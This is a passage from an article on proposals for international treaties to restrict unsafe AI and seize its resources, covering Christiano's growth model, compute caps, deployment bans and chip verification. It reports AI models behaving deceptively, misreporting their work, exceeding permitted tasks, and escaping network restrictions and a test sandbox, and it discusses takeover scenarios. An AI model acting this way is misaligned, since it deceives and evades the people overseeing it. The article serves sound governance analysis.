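# International coordination to restrict unsafe AI and to take the resources it controls

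## The proposal and the growth argument behind it

International coordination to restrict unsafe AI is an idea from AI governance that starts from a worry about competition. The most productive AI systems may be ones that work partly for ends their users never chose. If such systems are cheaper or more effective than well-behaved ones, people will have reason to use them anyway. States could agree to keep these systems out of use and work together to take away the money and property the systems have already gained, along with the resources of people who side with them.

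*Technical and social approaches to AI safety*, a 2015 essay by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano on the website Arbital, mentions both measures in a single line. (Alignment researchers try to build AI systems that pursue what people want them to pursue.) Christiano included the proposal in a short list of examples without advocating it, and he doubted that states would manage it in the cases where it would matter most. The essay is still a natural starting point because it gives a quantitative reason to fear even a small leak in a ban, which can be used to estimate, with a few lines of algebra, how much states would have to take.

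### Efficiency, safety and the gap

Christiano distinguishes technical and social approaches to the AI control problem, the problem of getting AI systems to do what their users want. A technical approach builds systems that are both efficient and safe, while a social approach organises people so that unsafe systems do not prevail even if they are more efficient. He thinks any solution needs some of both, and that strength in one can make up for weakness in the other.

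Christiano calls a system efficient if it is as cheap and effective, for the tasks people give it, as any other system that available technology allows. Human labour counts as part of the cost. As AI becomes cheaper relative to people, having a person check every decision becomes relatively more expensive, so in the long run an efficient system can require almost no human work. He calls a system safe if it applies its efforts as its users would want and they keep effective control over most of any money, other resources or influence it acquires. An unsafe system directs a significant share of its effort or gains to ends its users would not endorse.

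He puts a crude number on each property. Efficiency is the cost of doing a job with the best available system divided by the cost of doing it with the system in question, so a system that costs ten times as much as the best one is 10% efficient. Safety is the expected fraction of a system's output that the user captures, with the rest going to other ends. The efficiency gap is how much more an unsafe system can produce than the best safe one at the same cost.

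In the simplest version of the model, output is proportional to efficiency, and the user keeps the fraction that the AI doesn't divert. Suppose the only perfectly safe system is 10% efficient. A user who cares only about returns does better with a fully efficient unsafe system as long as it diverts less than 90% of its output. If the safe system is 90% efficient, the unsafe one is better for that user only if it diverts less than 10%. A larger efficiency gap therefore makes such users willing to tolerate more diversion, which strengthens the temptation to defect.

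Christiano warns against relying on conclusions that are very sensitive to this model, since many unsafe systems may not fit it at all. He says the model is compatible with many futurists' expectation that safety will be close to 0 or close to 1, because an intermediate value can express uncertainty about which a system will turn out to be.

Profit is one of three reasons Christiano gives for using unsafe systems. Some people might share the values that an efficient but unsafe system pursues, or might value the expansion of intelligence or complexity for its own sake. Others might be trading with someone or something that holds such values and is willing to subsidise the system's use. A tax or fine can deter people motivated by profit, but it has much less effect on people who approve of where the diverted share goes. This is presumably why Christiano mentions "sympathetic humans" as well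 as the systems when he writes about expropriation.

Someone with none of these motives may still find it hard to abstain. In an interview with Daniel Filan on the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano pointed out that if delegating work to AI is far more efficient than any other way to get things done, people have no good way to opt out. He said that getting out together "might be a very hard coordination problem".

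### What states would do, and where Christiano ranks it

The social answers on his list differ in who has to agree. AI researchers might coordinate to favor safe systems when developing and distributing AI. Alternatively, a single, especially safety-conscious project might do most of the development and keep a large enough lead that it could use safe but inefficient AI, either indefinitely or until someone makes safe AI efficient. The third example is political coordination between states.

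He expects at least some informal coordination among researchers, because engineers are generally happier working on projects they see as good for people, which puts unsafe projects at a slight disadvantage. He thinks this coordination will make up for small efficiency gaps, but he is unsure whether it will make up for large ones. He is somewhat sceptical that an early project could take over the world, or that it should.

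If unsafe systems were many times more efficient than safe ones, he would be surprised to see political coordination strong enough to block them, and he points to nuclear disarmament for comparison. If they were only modestly more efficient, an international agreement might not be necessary. Action by the most efficient jurisdictions would be enough, and regulation would only have to make unsafe projects very slightly harder. This is awkward for anyone who wants a treaty, because it implies that an agreement is most feasible when it is least necessary.

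Deployment means putting a trained model to use, whether for the public, for customers or inside the company that developed it, so a rule on deployment can apply to a system that no outsider ever sees. A trained model is stored as numbers called weights, and anyone with a copy of them and enough computers can run it. Compute is the processing work of training or running a model, and engineers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), the elementary calculations a chip performs. A treaty is a written agreement that binds the states that join it under international law, but generally not other states.

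Taking property comes in several legal forms. A freeze order blocks the use or transfer of property without changing who owns it, as when a bank must refuse withdrawals from an account. Confiscation, also called forfeiture, means taking property without compensation because it is linked to a wrong. Expropriation means a state taking property more generally, and the law usually requires the state to pay.

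Christiano writes "expropriate", but he means something closer to confiscation. Taking a data centre from an unsafe system and paying full market value for it would do little for his purpose, because the system would be as rich as before. Freezing the system's resources might achieve much of the same result while the freeze lasts, because the system couldn't reinvest them, and in Christiano's argument the danger comes from reinvestment.

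### Why a small share might not stay small

If unsafe systems are much more productive, the resources people invest in them compound faster than everything else, and the original human population's share of influence shrinks. Christiano writes in the Arbital essay that, in the current world, a tenfold productivity boost would correspond to a 30-fold to 1,000-fold increase in proportional influence per decade, depending on whether the comparison is with average growth or with rates of return on other investments.

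He does not show his calculation, but two round figures reproduce the range. If average growth is 4% a year, ten times that is 40%, which multiplies a holding by about 29 over ten years. If he started instead from a 10% return on capital, ten times that is 100%, which doubles a holding every year and multiplies it by 1,024 over ten years.

These figures are multiples of the unsafe holding itself. Its influence relative to everyone else rises more slowly, because everyone else is growing too. Ten years of growth at 4% multiplies the rest of the world's resources by about 1.5, and ten years at 10% by about 2.6. Dividing by that growth leaves increases of roughly 20-fold and 400-fold, which weakens the argument only slightly.

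(Yearly doubling is a pace Christiano uses elsewhere. In the talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* he remarks that at one doubling a year it does not take long to go from billions of dollars of economic impact to trillions. That is again about ten doublings, although there he means the impact of AI as a whole, safe and unsafe together.)

Now add seizure. Let unsafe resources grow at a rate u each year and all other resources at a rate g, and let authorities seize a share c of the unsafe resources at the end of every year. The share c is the seizure rate. Over a year, unsafe holdings change by a factor of (1+u)(1−c) and the rest by a factor of (1+g), so the ratio of unsafe to other resources changes by a factor of

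(1+u)(1−c) / (1+g)

The ratio stops rising when this factor equals 1, which happens when

c = (u−g) / (1+u)

If g is 4% and u is 40%, c is about 26%. If g is 10% and u is 100%, c is 45%. Authorities would have to take between a quarter and nearly half of everything unsafe systems own each year just to keep the ratio constant. If u is only 10% higher than g (4.4% against 4%, or 11% against 10%), c drops to about 0.4% or 0.9%.

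The table applies the same formulas to three sizes of advantage. Its last column assumes that unsafe systems start with 0.1% of all resources and that nobody seizes anything. Parity means that unsafe systems hold half of all resources.

| Advantage | Growth elsewhere (g) | Unsafe growth (u) | Seizure rate that holds the ratio steady | Rise in the ratio per decade without seizure | Years from 0.1% to parity |
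|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold | 4% | 40% | 26% | 20-fold | 23 |
| Tenfold | 10% | 100% | 45% | 395-fold | 12 |
| Twofold | 4% | 8% | 3.7% | 1.5-fold | 183 |
| Twofold | 10% | 20% | 8.3% | 2.4-fold | 79 |
| 10% | 4% | 4.4% | 0.4% | 1.04-fold | about 1,800 |
| 10% | 10% | 11% | 0.9% | 1.09-fold | about 760 |

Christiano wrote that as the gap grows, the time available, the incentive to defect and the necessary level of success all become extremely unfavourable. In the table, at a tenfold advantage, states have one or two decades and must seize resources at a far higher rate than authorities now seize criminal money. At a 10% advantage, they have centuries, and a seizure rate under 1% is enough.

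The longer states wait, the more they must seize each year. To hold the ratio of unsafe systems' resources to everyone else's steady, the yearly seizure must equal (u−g) times that ratio, as a share of everyone else's resources. When unsafe systems hold a thousandth as much as everyone else, that share is 0.04% in the slower tenfold case and 0.09% in the faster one. When they hold a tenth as much, it is 3.6% and 9%. Without seizure, the ratio rises from a thousandth to a tenth in 15 to 16 years in the slower case and in a little under 8 years in the faster one.

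Christiano thinks society could probably cope if unsafe systems were only 10% more efficient than safe ones, but he doubts that it could cope if they were ten times as efficient. He says he is sceptical of most social approaches, especially "the kinds of draconian approaches that could deal with very large efficiency gaps". The algebra supports the claim that larger gaps are harder to handle, but it doesn't show which seizure rates a society could sustain, and the only evidence he offers on that point is the comparison with disarmament. He also doesn't assess gaps between 10% and tenfold. A twofold advantage would require a seizure rate of roughly 4% to 8%, and it is not obvious whether achieving that would be closer to ordinary law enforcement or to the draconian approaches.

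The advice he draws from this is mainly for engineers. He thinks raising safe systems from 10% to 90% efficiency is worth more than raising them from 1% to 10%, because social measures have a decent chance of covering a 10% gap and little chance of covering larger ones. Going from 90% to 100% matters less.

### What the model leaves out

Constant growth is the most obviously unrealistic assumption. A sector that returns 40% or 100% a year would probably run short of good investments well before it owned half the world, so the parity dates are better read as a measure of urgency than as forecasts. The gap might also close if engineers made safe systems fully efficient. If that happened after ten years, and states had seized nothing in the meantime, unsafe holdings that began at 0.1% of all resources would have reached about 2% in the slower tenfold case and about 28% in the faster. States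 seem likely to be able to deal with a 2% share afterwards, but they may not be able to deal with 28%.

AI could instead speed up growth everywhere, which would make the same relative advantage harder to contain. For a tenfold advantage, the required seizure rate is 9g/(1+10g), where g is the rest of the world's growth rate. This rate approaches 90% as g rises. If the rest of the world grew at 30% a year, authorities would need to take about two-thirds of unsafe holdings annually.

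The model's assumption that unsafe systems reinvest everything they earn is too pessimistic, because on Christiano's definition the user of a partly safe system captures some of the output. If half goes to users who spend it or invest it safely, unsafe holdings grow at 20% instead of 40%, or 50% instead of 100%, and the required rates fall to about 13% and 27%. Users who put their half back into unsafe systems would reverse most of that reduction. Whether states destroy what they seize or pass it to safe users also makes some difference, but very little while the unsafe share is small.

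Detection probably matters more than any of this. The rate c is a share of all unsafe holdings, and authorities can take only what they find. If they find half of the holdings in a given year, they must seize about 51% of what they find in the slower tenfold case and 90% in the faster. These figures assume that they find a fresh half each year. If the same assets stay hidden every year, they grow at the full rate u, and no seizure rate on the visible part is enough in the long run. If a single raid took nine-tenths of everything unsafe systems own, the remaining tenth would regain the holdings' former size relative to the rest of the world in a little under eight years in the slower tenfold case and a little under four in the faster. A holdout, a state that stays outside the agreement, would have the same effect as a perfect hiding place if it sheltered unsafe assets. This seems to be the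 best argument for international coordination, and also a good reason to doubt that it would succeed.

The formula assumes that authorities can seize resources without resistance, and it has no term for violence. Unsafe systems with enough wealth could buy lawyers, political allies, private security and eventually weapons. All of these would lower the rate at which states can seize resources, while the rate they need would stay the same. There may be a ratio beyond which seizure is no longer possible. The model cannot be used to calculate this ratio, but if it exists, the case for acting early is stronger.

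A yearly seizure rate is also useful only if AI development takes years. In a postscript on "foom", or very abrupt AI progress, Christiano considers development that goes from obscurity to radically superhuman systems in days or weeks while the rest of the world carries on at its usual pace. Courts and treaties would play no part. The first developers might take over before anyone caught up, and he notes that this would lower the technical bar, since an AI that was ten times less efficient would perhaps need ten weeks for the takeover instead of one. The delay would matter only if competitors were close behind. He does not think this scenario very likely, but readers who do will have little use for a seizure rate.

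### From shares of resources to influence

Holding the ratio steady is a sensible goal only if a party's share of resources is a fair guide to its influence over what happens. Christiano examined that premise four years later in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). The assumption is that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous strategy that captures a similar amount of flexible influence. Flexible influence, such as money, is useful for many different goals. "Stealing" a strategy means copying it.

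Christiano opens with a world in which unaligned AI controls 1% of resources and humans control 99%. One might hope that at least 99% of the universe's resources would then end up serving things humans like. Jessica Taylor proved a version of this argument in *strategies for coalitions in unit sum games*. In her game, the players divide a fixed total, and the rules are the same for every player. Suppose a coalition contains at least (k−1)/k of the players, where k is a whole number greater than 1. Its members split into k−1 groups, each as large as the opposing coalition, and each group independently copies the opponents' way of choosing actions. By symmetry, every group has the same expected share as the opponents, whose share is therefore at most 1/k of the total. With k = 100, the humans' expected share is at least 99%.

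Taylor also proved that a majority can sometimes get far more than its proportional share. In a game that rewards only those who pick the most popular action, a majority that agrees on a random choice can take almost everything, so no minority has a guaranteed share. Expropriation resembles this second result more than the first, because humans who coordinate to take resources from unsafe systems can hope to increase their share rather than just keep it, as they might by copying those systems.

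The guarantee has limits even in theory. A commenter on Taylor's post pointed out that in some games, a coalition of just under two-thirds of the players can get no more than half of the total. Taylor herself names a harder problem, which is that copying a strategy requires knowing what it is. In the real world, the best way to gain resources also depends on one's position, so it is not obvious what copying would involve.

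The efficiency gap is a failure of the strategy-stealing assumption. If the best strategy is to run the most productive AI available, and only unsafe AI is that productive, humans who insist on safety cannot copy it. The growth model represents this failure as the difference between u and g, but it leaves out others. Taylor's players divide a fixed total, whereas a real party can gain bargaining power by threatening to destroy value. Humans need food, clean air and freedom from epidemics, and software does not, so some kinds of conflict would hurt humans much more. An unsafe system might also be better at persuading people than at making money. In any of these cases, a system with 0.1% of the world's resources could have well over 0.1% of the influence, and keeping its share constant would not be enough.

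Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI risk, raised a related objection in the comments on Christiano's post. He argued that an AI that respects its user's wishes will also respect the user's mistakes, and that one common mistake is failing to understand a complex or subtle strategy well enough to copy it. Christiano answered that he meant broader wishes than Dai supposed. He had in mind something closer to "make me money, and then make sure I stay in control of it" than to an order to start a particular business, but the two did not settle the matter.

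Christiano also conceded that the argument could fail in another way. He was particularly worried that people might give what they own to an unaligned AI because the idea appealed to them at that moment. Such gifts could raise unsafe AI's share of resources even if it had no advantage in productivity. If unsafe AI held 0.1% of the world's resources and the owners of 0.1% of the rest gave theirs to it in one year, its holdings would roughly double. A seizure rate based on growth alone would then be too low, and states would have a reason to monitor donors as well as the AI systems.

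With some technologies, influence may not depend on resources at all. Christiano (2018), in *Surveil things, not people*, considers a point at which anyone free to use one person's share of humanity's resources could easily destroy the world. The 0.1% in the growth model equals the average shares of about eight million people, out of a world population of about eight billion. Seizure would help little against such a technology, because it works by limiting the total resources that unsafe AI controls, and here a tiny remainder would be enough. States would have to keep people from using the technology. The danger need not come from AI. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from the research organisation Forethought, lists bioweapons, drone swarms and nanotechnology alongside AI takeover among the challenges that rapid AI progress could bring.

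This is why Christiano (2016), in *Handling destructive technology*, accepts that solving AI control is just "delaying the inevitable" as far as the need for global coordination goes. On this view, even a technical solution that completely closed the efficiency gap would only postpone the day when states need to be able to agree on what to forbid. He still thinks the work has a high impact. A delay is worth much more if states are likely to use it to build institutions that can keep a dangerous technology out of use.

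## What an agreement would forbid

States that wanted to keep unsafe AI out of use would have to agree on how to recognise an unsafe system and which act involving it to ban. Inspectors would find Christiano's definition hard to apply, because nobody can tell from examining a model what share of its effort goes to ends its users wouldn't endorse. Drafters therefore rely on proxies that officials can check. The main ones are the compute used to train the model, its measured capabilities, its observed behaviour, and a safety case, which is a developer's documented argument that the risks are acceptably low.

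### How to recognise an unsafe system

Developers can estimate compute before training starts, so a limit on it can block a system before it is built. Once negotiators have set the limit, officials need little judgment to apply it. But compute indicates how capable a model is likely to be, and only very indirectly whether it is safe. A limit would forbid a large model that served its users perfectly but allow a small one that cheated them. In terms of the growth argument, a limit would restrict how productive any system could become, but it wouldn't close the efficiency gap.

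A fixed compute limit would also have to be lowered over time. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that pace, a limit of 10^24 FLOP would have to drop to 10^22 in a little over four years to keep the same capability out of reach.

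Scher and colleagues would rather limit capabilities directly, but they settle for limiting compute because nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained. Testing a finished model has problems too. Miotti and Wasil (2023), in *Taking control*, a set of recommendations for that year's AI Safety Summit in Britain, point out that nobody has a complete list of dangerous capabilities, and that people regularly discover new ones long after a model has reached millions of users. Whoever runs the tests, probably a government institute, would have to decide whether a model exceeds the limit.

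A ban on capability would also be new to most legal systems. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found such bans in only a handful of places, with no precedent in domestic AI law, whereas bans on conduct can build on existing rules. Some countries permit an activity on conditions, while Peru, Chile, France, Germany and Singapore use only absolute bans, so the same treaty clause would not fit equally well into all of their laws.

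Observed behaviour comes closest to what Christiano meant. A tester can give a model a task with clear limits and see whether it oversteps them or misreports what it did. But a capable model might behave well during the test and badly afterwards, and today the tester is often the company that wants to sell the model.

A safety case shifts the burden of proof to the developer, who must convince a regulator that its system is safe. Miotti and Wasil want, at minimum, compelling evidence that a system will not deceive people of its own accord. Their other examples include showing that the developer understands how the system reaches its conclusions, and that breaking its safeguards would cost more than, say, $100,000. They admit that AI experts do not know how to provide this kind of proof, so for now a strict safety-case rule would effectively ban every system above the level where it applied.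 A lenient rule would depend on regulators noticing when a persuasive argument is wrong.

### Which act to ban

A developer trains a model, usually tries it out in-house, and may then sell access to it or publish its weights. States could step in at any of these points, or later, once the model is running.

| Act restricted | What the rule catches | What it misses | Who would probably decide |
|---|---|---|---|
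| Training | New systems, before anyone can use or steal them | Models that already exist | An international body or a national licensing authority |
| Internal use | A developer's private use of its own model | Use that outsiders can't see | A regulator with access to the developer's computers |
| Public release | Sales and customer access | Whatever the developer does with the model itself | A market regulator, or the developer if no law applies |
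| Release of weights | Copies that anyone could run and modify | Theft, and weights already in circulation | A licensing or export authority |
| Continued operation | Models that turn out to be dangerous after launch | Copies on computers that officials don't know about | An emergency authority with power over developers and data centres |

The act an agreement forbids limits what evidence officials can use. A ban on training has to rely on evidence about compute and plans, because there is no finished model to test. Officials have much better evidence once they can study how a model behaves in ordinary use, but by then the model may already have done damage or spread to places they can't reach.

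### A ban on training

Scher and his co-authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit whose researchers have long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction. Their draft is the most detailed version of a training ban, with fifteen articles and a commentary, though they describe many of its numbers as guesses. It targets artificial superintelligence, which they define as AI with enough superhuman ability to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Because inspectors could not wait for proof that an AI had that ability, Article II treats any unauthorised development beyond the agreement's limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever the developer's stated purpose.

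The draft is open to all states, but the United States and China would run it. Under Article III they are the initial members of an Executive Council, which can act only by consensus, and each can veto decisions by the agreement's technical body. In an urgent case, the head of that body could change a compute threshold at once, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it. Under Article XIV the Council can also amend the treaty for everyone, so a third country would be accepting rules that the United States and China could later rewrite without its consent. The authors give the two countries this role because they estimate that an American pause alone would gain around six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries without global enforcement would last perhaps a couple of years before someone else caught up. Taiwan, where most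 of the world's AI chips are made, could declare itself bound without formally joining.

Article IV would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer would have to hand over its code, data and compute estimate in advance, use only techniques from an approved list, and get written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller runs would need no permission. The technical body could make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars, even for runs above 10^24 FLOP.

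These limits are low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in mid-2025, took about 3×10^24 FLOP to train, so the draft would forbid developers from training new models on the scale of some already in wide use. Scher and colleagues set the training limit this low to allow for future improvements in algorithms.

Under Article V, each party would have 120 days to move every cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 AI chips into facilities it has declared to the technical body. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Owners would keep their chips and could still use them for permitted work. Whether a forced move counts as a taking of property is a separate legal question. Under Article VI, parties would track newly made chips and normally refuse to sell them to states outside the agreement.

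The size of an undeclared cluster matters because it determines how long an illegal run would take. According to Scher and colleagues, 16 H100s working at a realistic but optimistic rate would reach the lower threshold of 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days and the upper threshold of 10^24 FLOP in two years.

That protection lasts only if algorithms don't improve. If they improved threefold each year, then after a little over four years the week-long run would produce what the two-year run produces now. This is the best argument for Article VIII, which restricts research and is probably the article researchers would resist most. It covers research into better training methods for general-purpose AI, training across scattered sites, better ways to make AI chips, and more efficient chip designs. The technical body would classify each restricted activity as controlled, so that states must monitor it, or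 prohibited. Nobody could fund, teach or publish prohibited research. Work on specific applications such as drug discovery would remain unrestricted if it didn't advance general abilities.

The paper calls restrictions on research "normally a bad idea" but defends this one as a necessity. The case is fairly strong if one accepts the aim of holding capabilities still for decades. The boundary of the restriction is a problem, though, because a method that makes a medical model cheaper to train may well make a general model cheaper too, and the officials who set the boundary could move it as the field changed.

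Existing models would face much looser rules than new ones. People could keep running them, however much compute went into them. By mid-2025 there were between 50 and 100 models above the 10^24 FLOP line, and many had published weights, which no treaty could recall. The draft would ban further training of these models above 10^23 FLOP. That ban looks easier to break than the one on new models. At the assumed rate, 16 H100s would reach 10^23 FLOP in about 73 days, and anyone could own that many chips without declaring them.

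Another reason for leaving running models alone was the drafters' judgement that the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem able to do much to advance superintelligence just by being used. They accept that once a model exists that could cause catastrophic harm merely by running, states would also have to control its use. That point may be close. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that its GPT-6 Astra model had reached the "critical" level for cybersecurity, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. The company said that, given the right tools and access, the model could find new vulnerabilities and work out how to attack secure systems without human help. If the draft came into force now as worded, GPT-6 Astra would count as an existing model and could stay in service.

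The agreement would have no end date. A state could leave on 12 months' notice if it decided that extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests. During the notice period, however, Article XV would require it to put its larger chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment under Council-approved control, or make them permanently unusable. It is hard to see why a government set on racing to superintelligence would comply. Scher and colleagues concede that barriers to exit are difficult in practice. They mention switches that would let the United States and China each permanently shut off the other's clusters, but do not include them in their draft.

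### Designs that act at deployment

Several proposals focus more on what happens after training. A 2023 paper by Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposes a Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that matches people across all intellectual work. MAGIC would be the only laboratory in the world allowed to build the most advanced systems.

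Miotti and Wasil's version would ban everyone else from training above 10^24 FLOP, the same limit Scher and colleagues chose two years later. Companies would need a safety case between that limit and a lower "danger" threshold. They also drafted *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), which takes some principles from the nuclear non-proliferation and chemical weapons treaties.

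Unlike the later draft, MAGIC provides for emergencies with models already in use. Officials would watch for signs of danger, alert one another, and then tell the developer, or the company whose computers run the model, to stop a training run or cut off customers' access. They would hold drills every few months. In one suggested drill, the government would work with OpenAI to take ChatGPT offline for a few minutes. This seems useful to practise, and a single country could start without waiting for a treaty. These procedures would do little about a model whose weights are public, since no single company could switch it off.

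Existential Risk Observatory's *New AI safety treaty paper out* describes a conditional treaty, in which states would agree now to pause AI if AI safety institutes determine that its risks have become unacceptable. These institutes are public bodies in Britain, the United States, China and elsewhere that test advanced models. Governments that disagree about how dangerous AI is could still sign, because the treaty would require little of them unless the institutes made that determination.

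Much then depends on what triggers the restrictions. *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty* would let the institutes decide when AI is too close to a loss of control, on the grounds that they know how to test models and are independent of the mostly private laboratories. Developers could go on building more general systems if they showed a regulator that the risk of losing control was below, for example, 0.002% a year, or one in 50,000. It is not clear how anyone would measure that risk.

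The longer paper on the idea, *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) by Rebecca Scholefield and two co-authors, cites a list of capabilities associated with loss of control, including persuasion, work as an autonomous agent and general research ability. Customers also pay for these capabilities. A finding based on any one of them would probably come too early to be acceptable, so the institutes would have to judge combinations, and they could disagree. Even public institutes that are independent of companies would not be independent of governments that want to win an AI race.

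*International governance of civilian AI* (2023), by Robert Trager and colleagues, proposes that an international organisation certify jurisdictions rather than license companies or models. The organisation would check whether a state's AI rules, and its enforcement of them, met a common standard. Certified states would refuse to import goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified states, and could refuse to sell those states specialised chips. This leaves regulation in national hands and gives uncertified states a commercial reason to comply. However, it does less about AI that an uncertified state builds and uses at home, particularly if that state has a large market and makes its own chips.

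Some of the groundwork for an agreement exists. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), an index, grades countries partly on whether their accreditation bodies belong to an international mutual-recognition arrangement and whether they have signed a cooperation agreement involving AI with another country. A country could meet both criteria and still have weak rules on dangerous models.

The European Union already has a regional version of the power to take a model off the market. Under its AI Act, the European Commission supervises general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. The Commission can act on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of independent scientists. It can demand documents, evaluate the model and open talks with the company that may end in binding commitments. It can also ask the company to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw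 or recall the model, and can fine a company that refuses. The Act's strictest duties apply to models that pose systemic risk, which it presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, ten times the level at which Scher and colleagues would ban training altogether.

The Act applies to any company that puts a model on the EU market, including American and Chinese ones. But a recall in Europe would not oblige the company to stop selling the model elsewhere, and the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. It would generally not cover a model that a company outside Europe keeps for its own use. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules only since 2 August 2026, so it has probably not yet ordered a recall. Still, the steps are already written into law, unlike those in any of the global proposals.

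### The GPT-6.1 Astra decision

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra, instead of launching it in October as planned. Rai (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that in internal tests the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor and sometimes failed to disclose accurately what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its permitted tasks without checking back. OpenAI judged the model by its observed behaviour, at the point of public release.

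The test picked up something that a compute limit would have missed. Any limit low enough to stop GPT-6.1 Astra would presumably also have stopped GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released only weeks earlier. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the newer model was less prone to "model laziness", or giving up before a task is finished. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that in safety and alignment "there's a trade-off". That looks like a small instance of Christiano's efficiency gap, in which the more persistent model is also the one that oversteps.

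OpenAI withheld this version from customers, but it kept the model and plans to keep refining it while it investigates what went wrong. The company also set the standard, ran the tests and interpreted the results, and it could lower the standard next month. A rival whose model behaved just as badly would have been free to release it the same week and win the customers OpenAI had turned away. To turn a decision like this into a treaty rule, states would need a common standard, testers from outside the company, and the power to stop a launch by any developer in any member country.

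### Whether a ban on deployment is enough

There is a reasonable case for restricting deployment alone. A complete ban on using unsafe systems would prevent the growth that worries Christiano, even if laboratories trained whatever they liked. Researchers could still study dangerous models directly. OpenAI learned about GPT-6.1 Astra's faults only because it had built the model. States would also not need to police what people publish.

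The ban is hard to make complete because a developer can use its own model to write software, trade securities or design the next model without selling it to anyone. A treaty could forbid such internal use, but inspectors would then have to work out what a model was doing on a company's computers. Scher and colleagues think this is much harder than telling whether someone is training a new model.

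Harm can also come before deployment. Mint reported that on 20 September 2026 an OpenAI research model still in training, which was supposed to have no internet access, got around its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, and the company stopped the run about two and a half hours later. Digital Trends reported that in an earlier incident, OpenAI agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and gained access to systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A rule on public release would have applied to neither case, and even a rule on internal use might exempt training and testing, as EU law does before a model reaches the market.

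A developer that obeys a deployment ban still has the model's weights on its servers, where a foreign intelligence service or a disgruntled employee might copy them and use the model without permission. If the weights become public, the ban has to be enforced against everyone with enough chips to run the model, which for smaller models could be a very large number of people. States that restricted only deployment would therefore need strict security rules for the models they kept off the market. They would probably also want a veto over training any model that would be too dangerous if stolen.

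## How compliance would be checked

States that accepted limits like these would want to verify that the others were keeping to them. For AI, verification mostly means keeping track of chips. Large numbers of AI chips need buildings, power and cooling, which makes them harder to hide than model weights, which fit on a hard drive, or a better training method, which a person can remember.

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, argue that any computing capacity large enough to break an agreement has to be under some form of control. Officials therefore have to make sure new chips go only to monitored sites, find the chips that are already elsewhere, and stop anyone from misusing the monitored ones. Koopmanschap and Barten sorted the measures in eight published proposals by these tasks and found that monitored sites had received most of the attention. They expect the search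 for hidden chips to fail first.

Koopmanschap and Barten work at Existential Risk Observatory, and several of the other researchers cited here work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Both organisations have proposed treaties, so these researchers' doubts about enforcement probably deserve more weight than their optimism.

### Following new chips

Only a few companies can make advanced AI chips. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced processors, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that goes with them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, monitors would track each AI chip from the factory through testing and assembly to a declared site. States would give at least 14 days' notice before anyone moved chips, and would update their registers every 90 days. If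 monitors couldn't track a factory's output, the factory would have to stop making AI chips.

Koopmanschap and Barten expect chip monitoring to be technically sufficient today, because in the worst case states could halt production at a handful of plants. It would also work fairly well if small numbers of chips became dangerous, since monitors would track each chip. China's growing chip industry complicates monitoring, and its factories would have to admit foreign monitors.

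*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes how an auditor could use sales records to trace chips after they leave the factory. For a random sample of American exports, the auditor would compare the export licence with the invoice, the purchase order and the buyer's statement of intended use, then match these against the carrier's tracking data and the warehouse's record of what arrived. A mismatch would suggest that someone diverted the chips. Companies and officials already know how to do this, but Avellar and Grunewald rate its effectiveness as low. Sellers can forge documents, and chips are hard to trace once they pass through the many small resellers around the world.

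The chips could provide better evidence of their location. Each advanced AI chip contains a unique cryptographic key that lets it prove its identity. A server at a known location sends the chip a short message, the chip returns a reply signed with its key, and the server times the round trip. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is no more than about 1,000 kilometres away.

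Engineers have built a rudimentary version for H100s, and Nvidia is developing its own. Avellar and Grunewald rate the method as highly effective but new, and estimate that a server network would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The method can't locate chips that are still in crates. A smuggler might also take over one of the servers, or use very fast private lines to make a chip seem closer to a server than it is. Owners of chips already in use could refuse to install the necessary software.

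A cruder method is to give an owner 24 to 48 hours to deliver a particular chip to a nearby American embassy. This would probably disrupt data centres very little, since they already replace faulty chips. But embassy staff would have to recognise a fake or a switched serial number.

Tracking new production would not account for chips already sold. Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures from the research organisation Epoch AI, which counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. They think investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving on the order of a million untraced, or about 5% of the total. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China.

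### Finding hidden data centres

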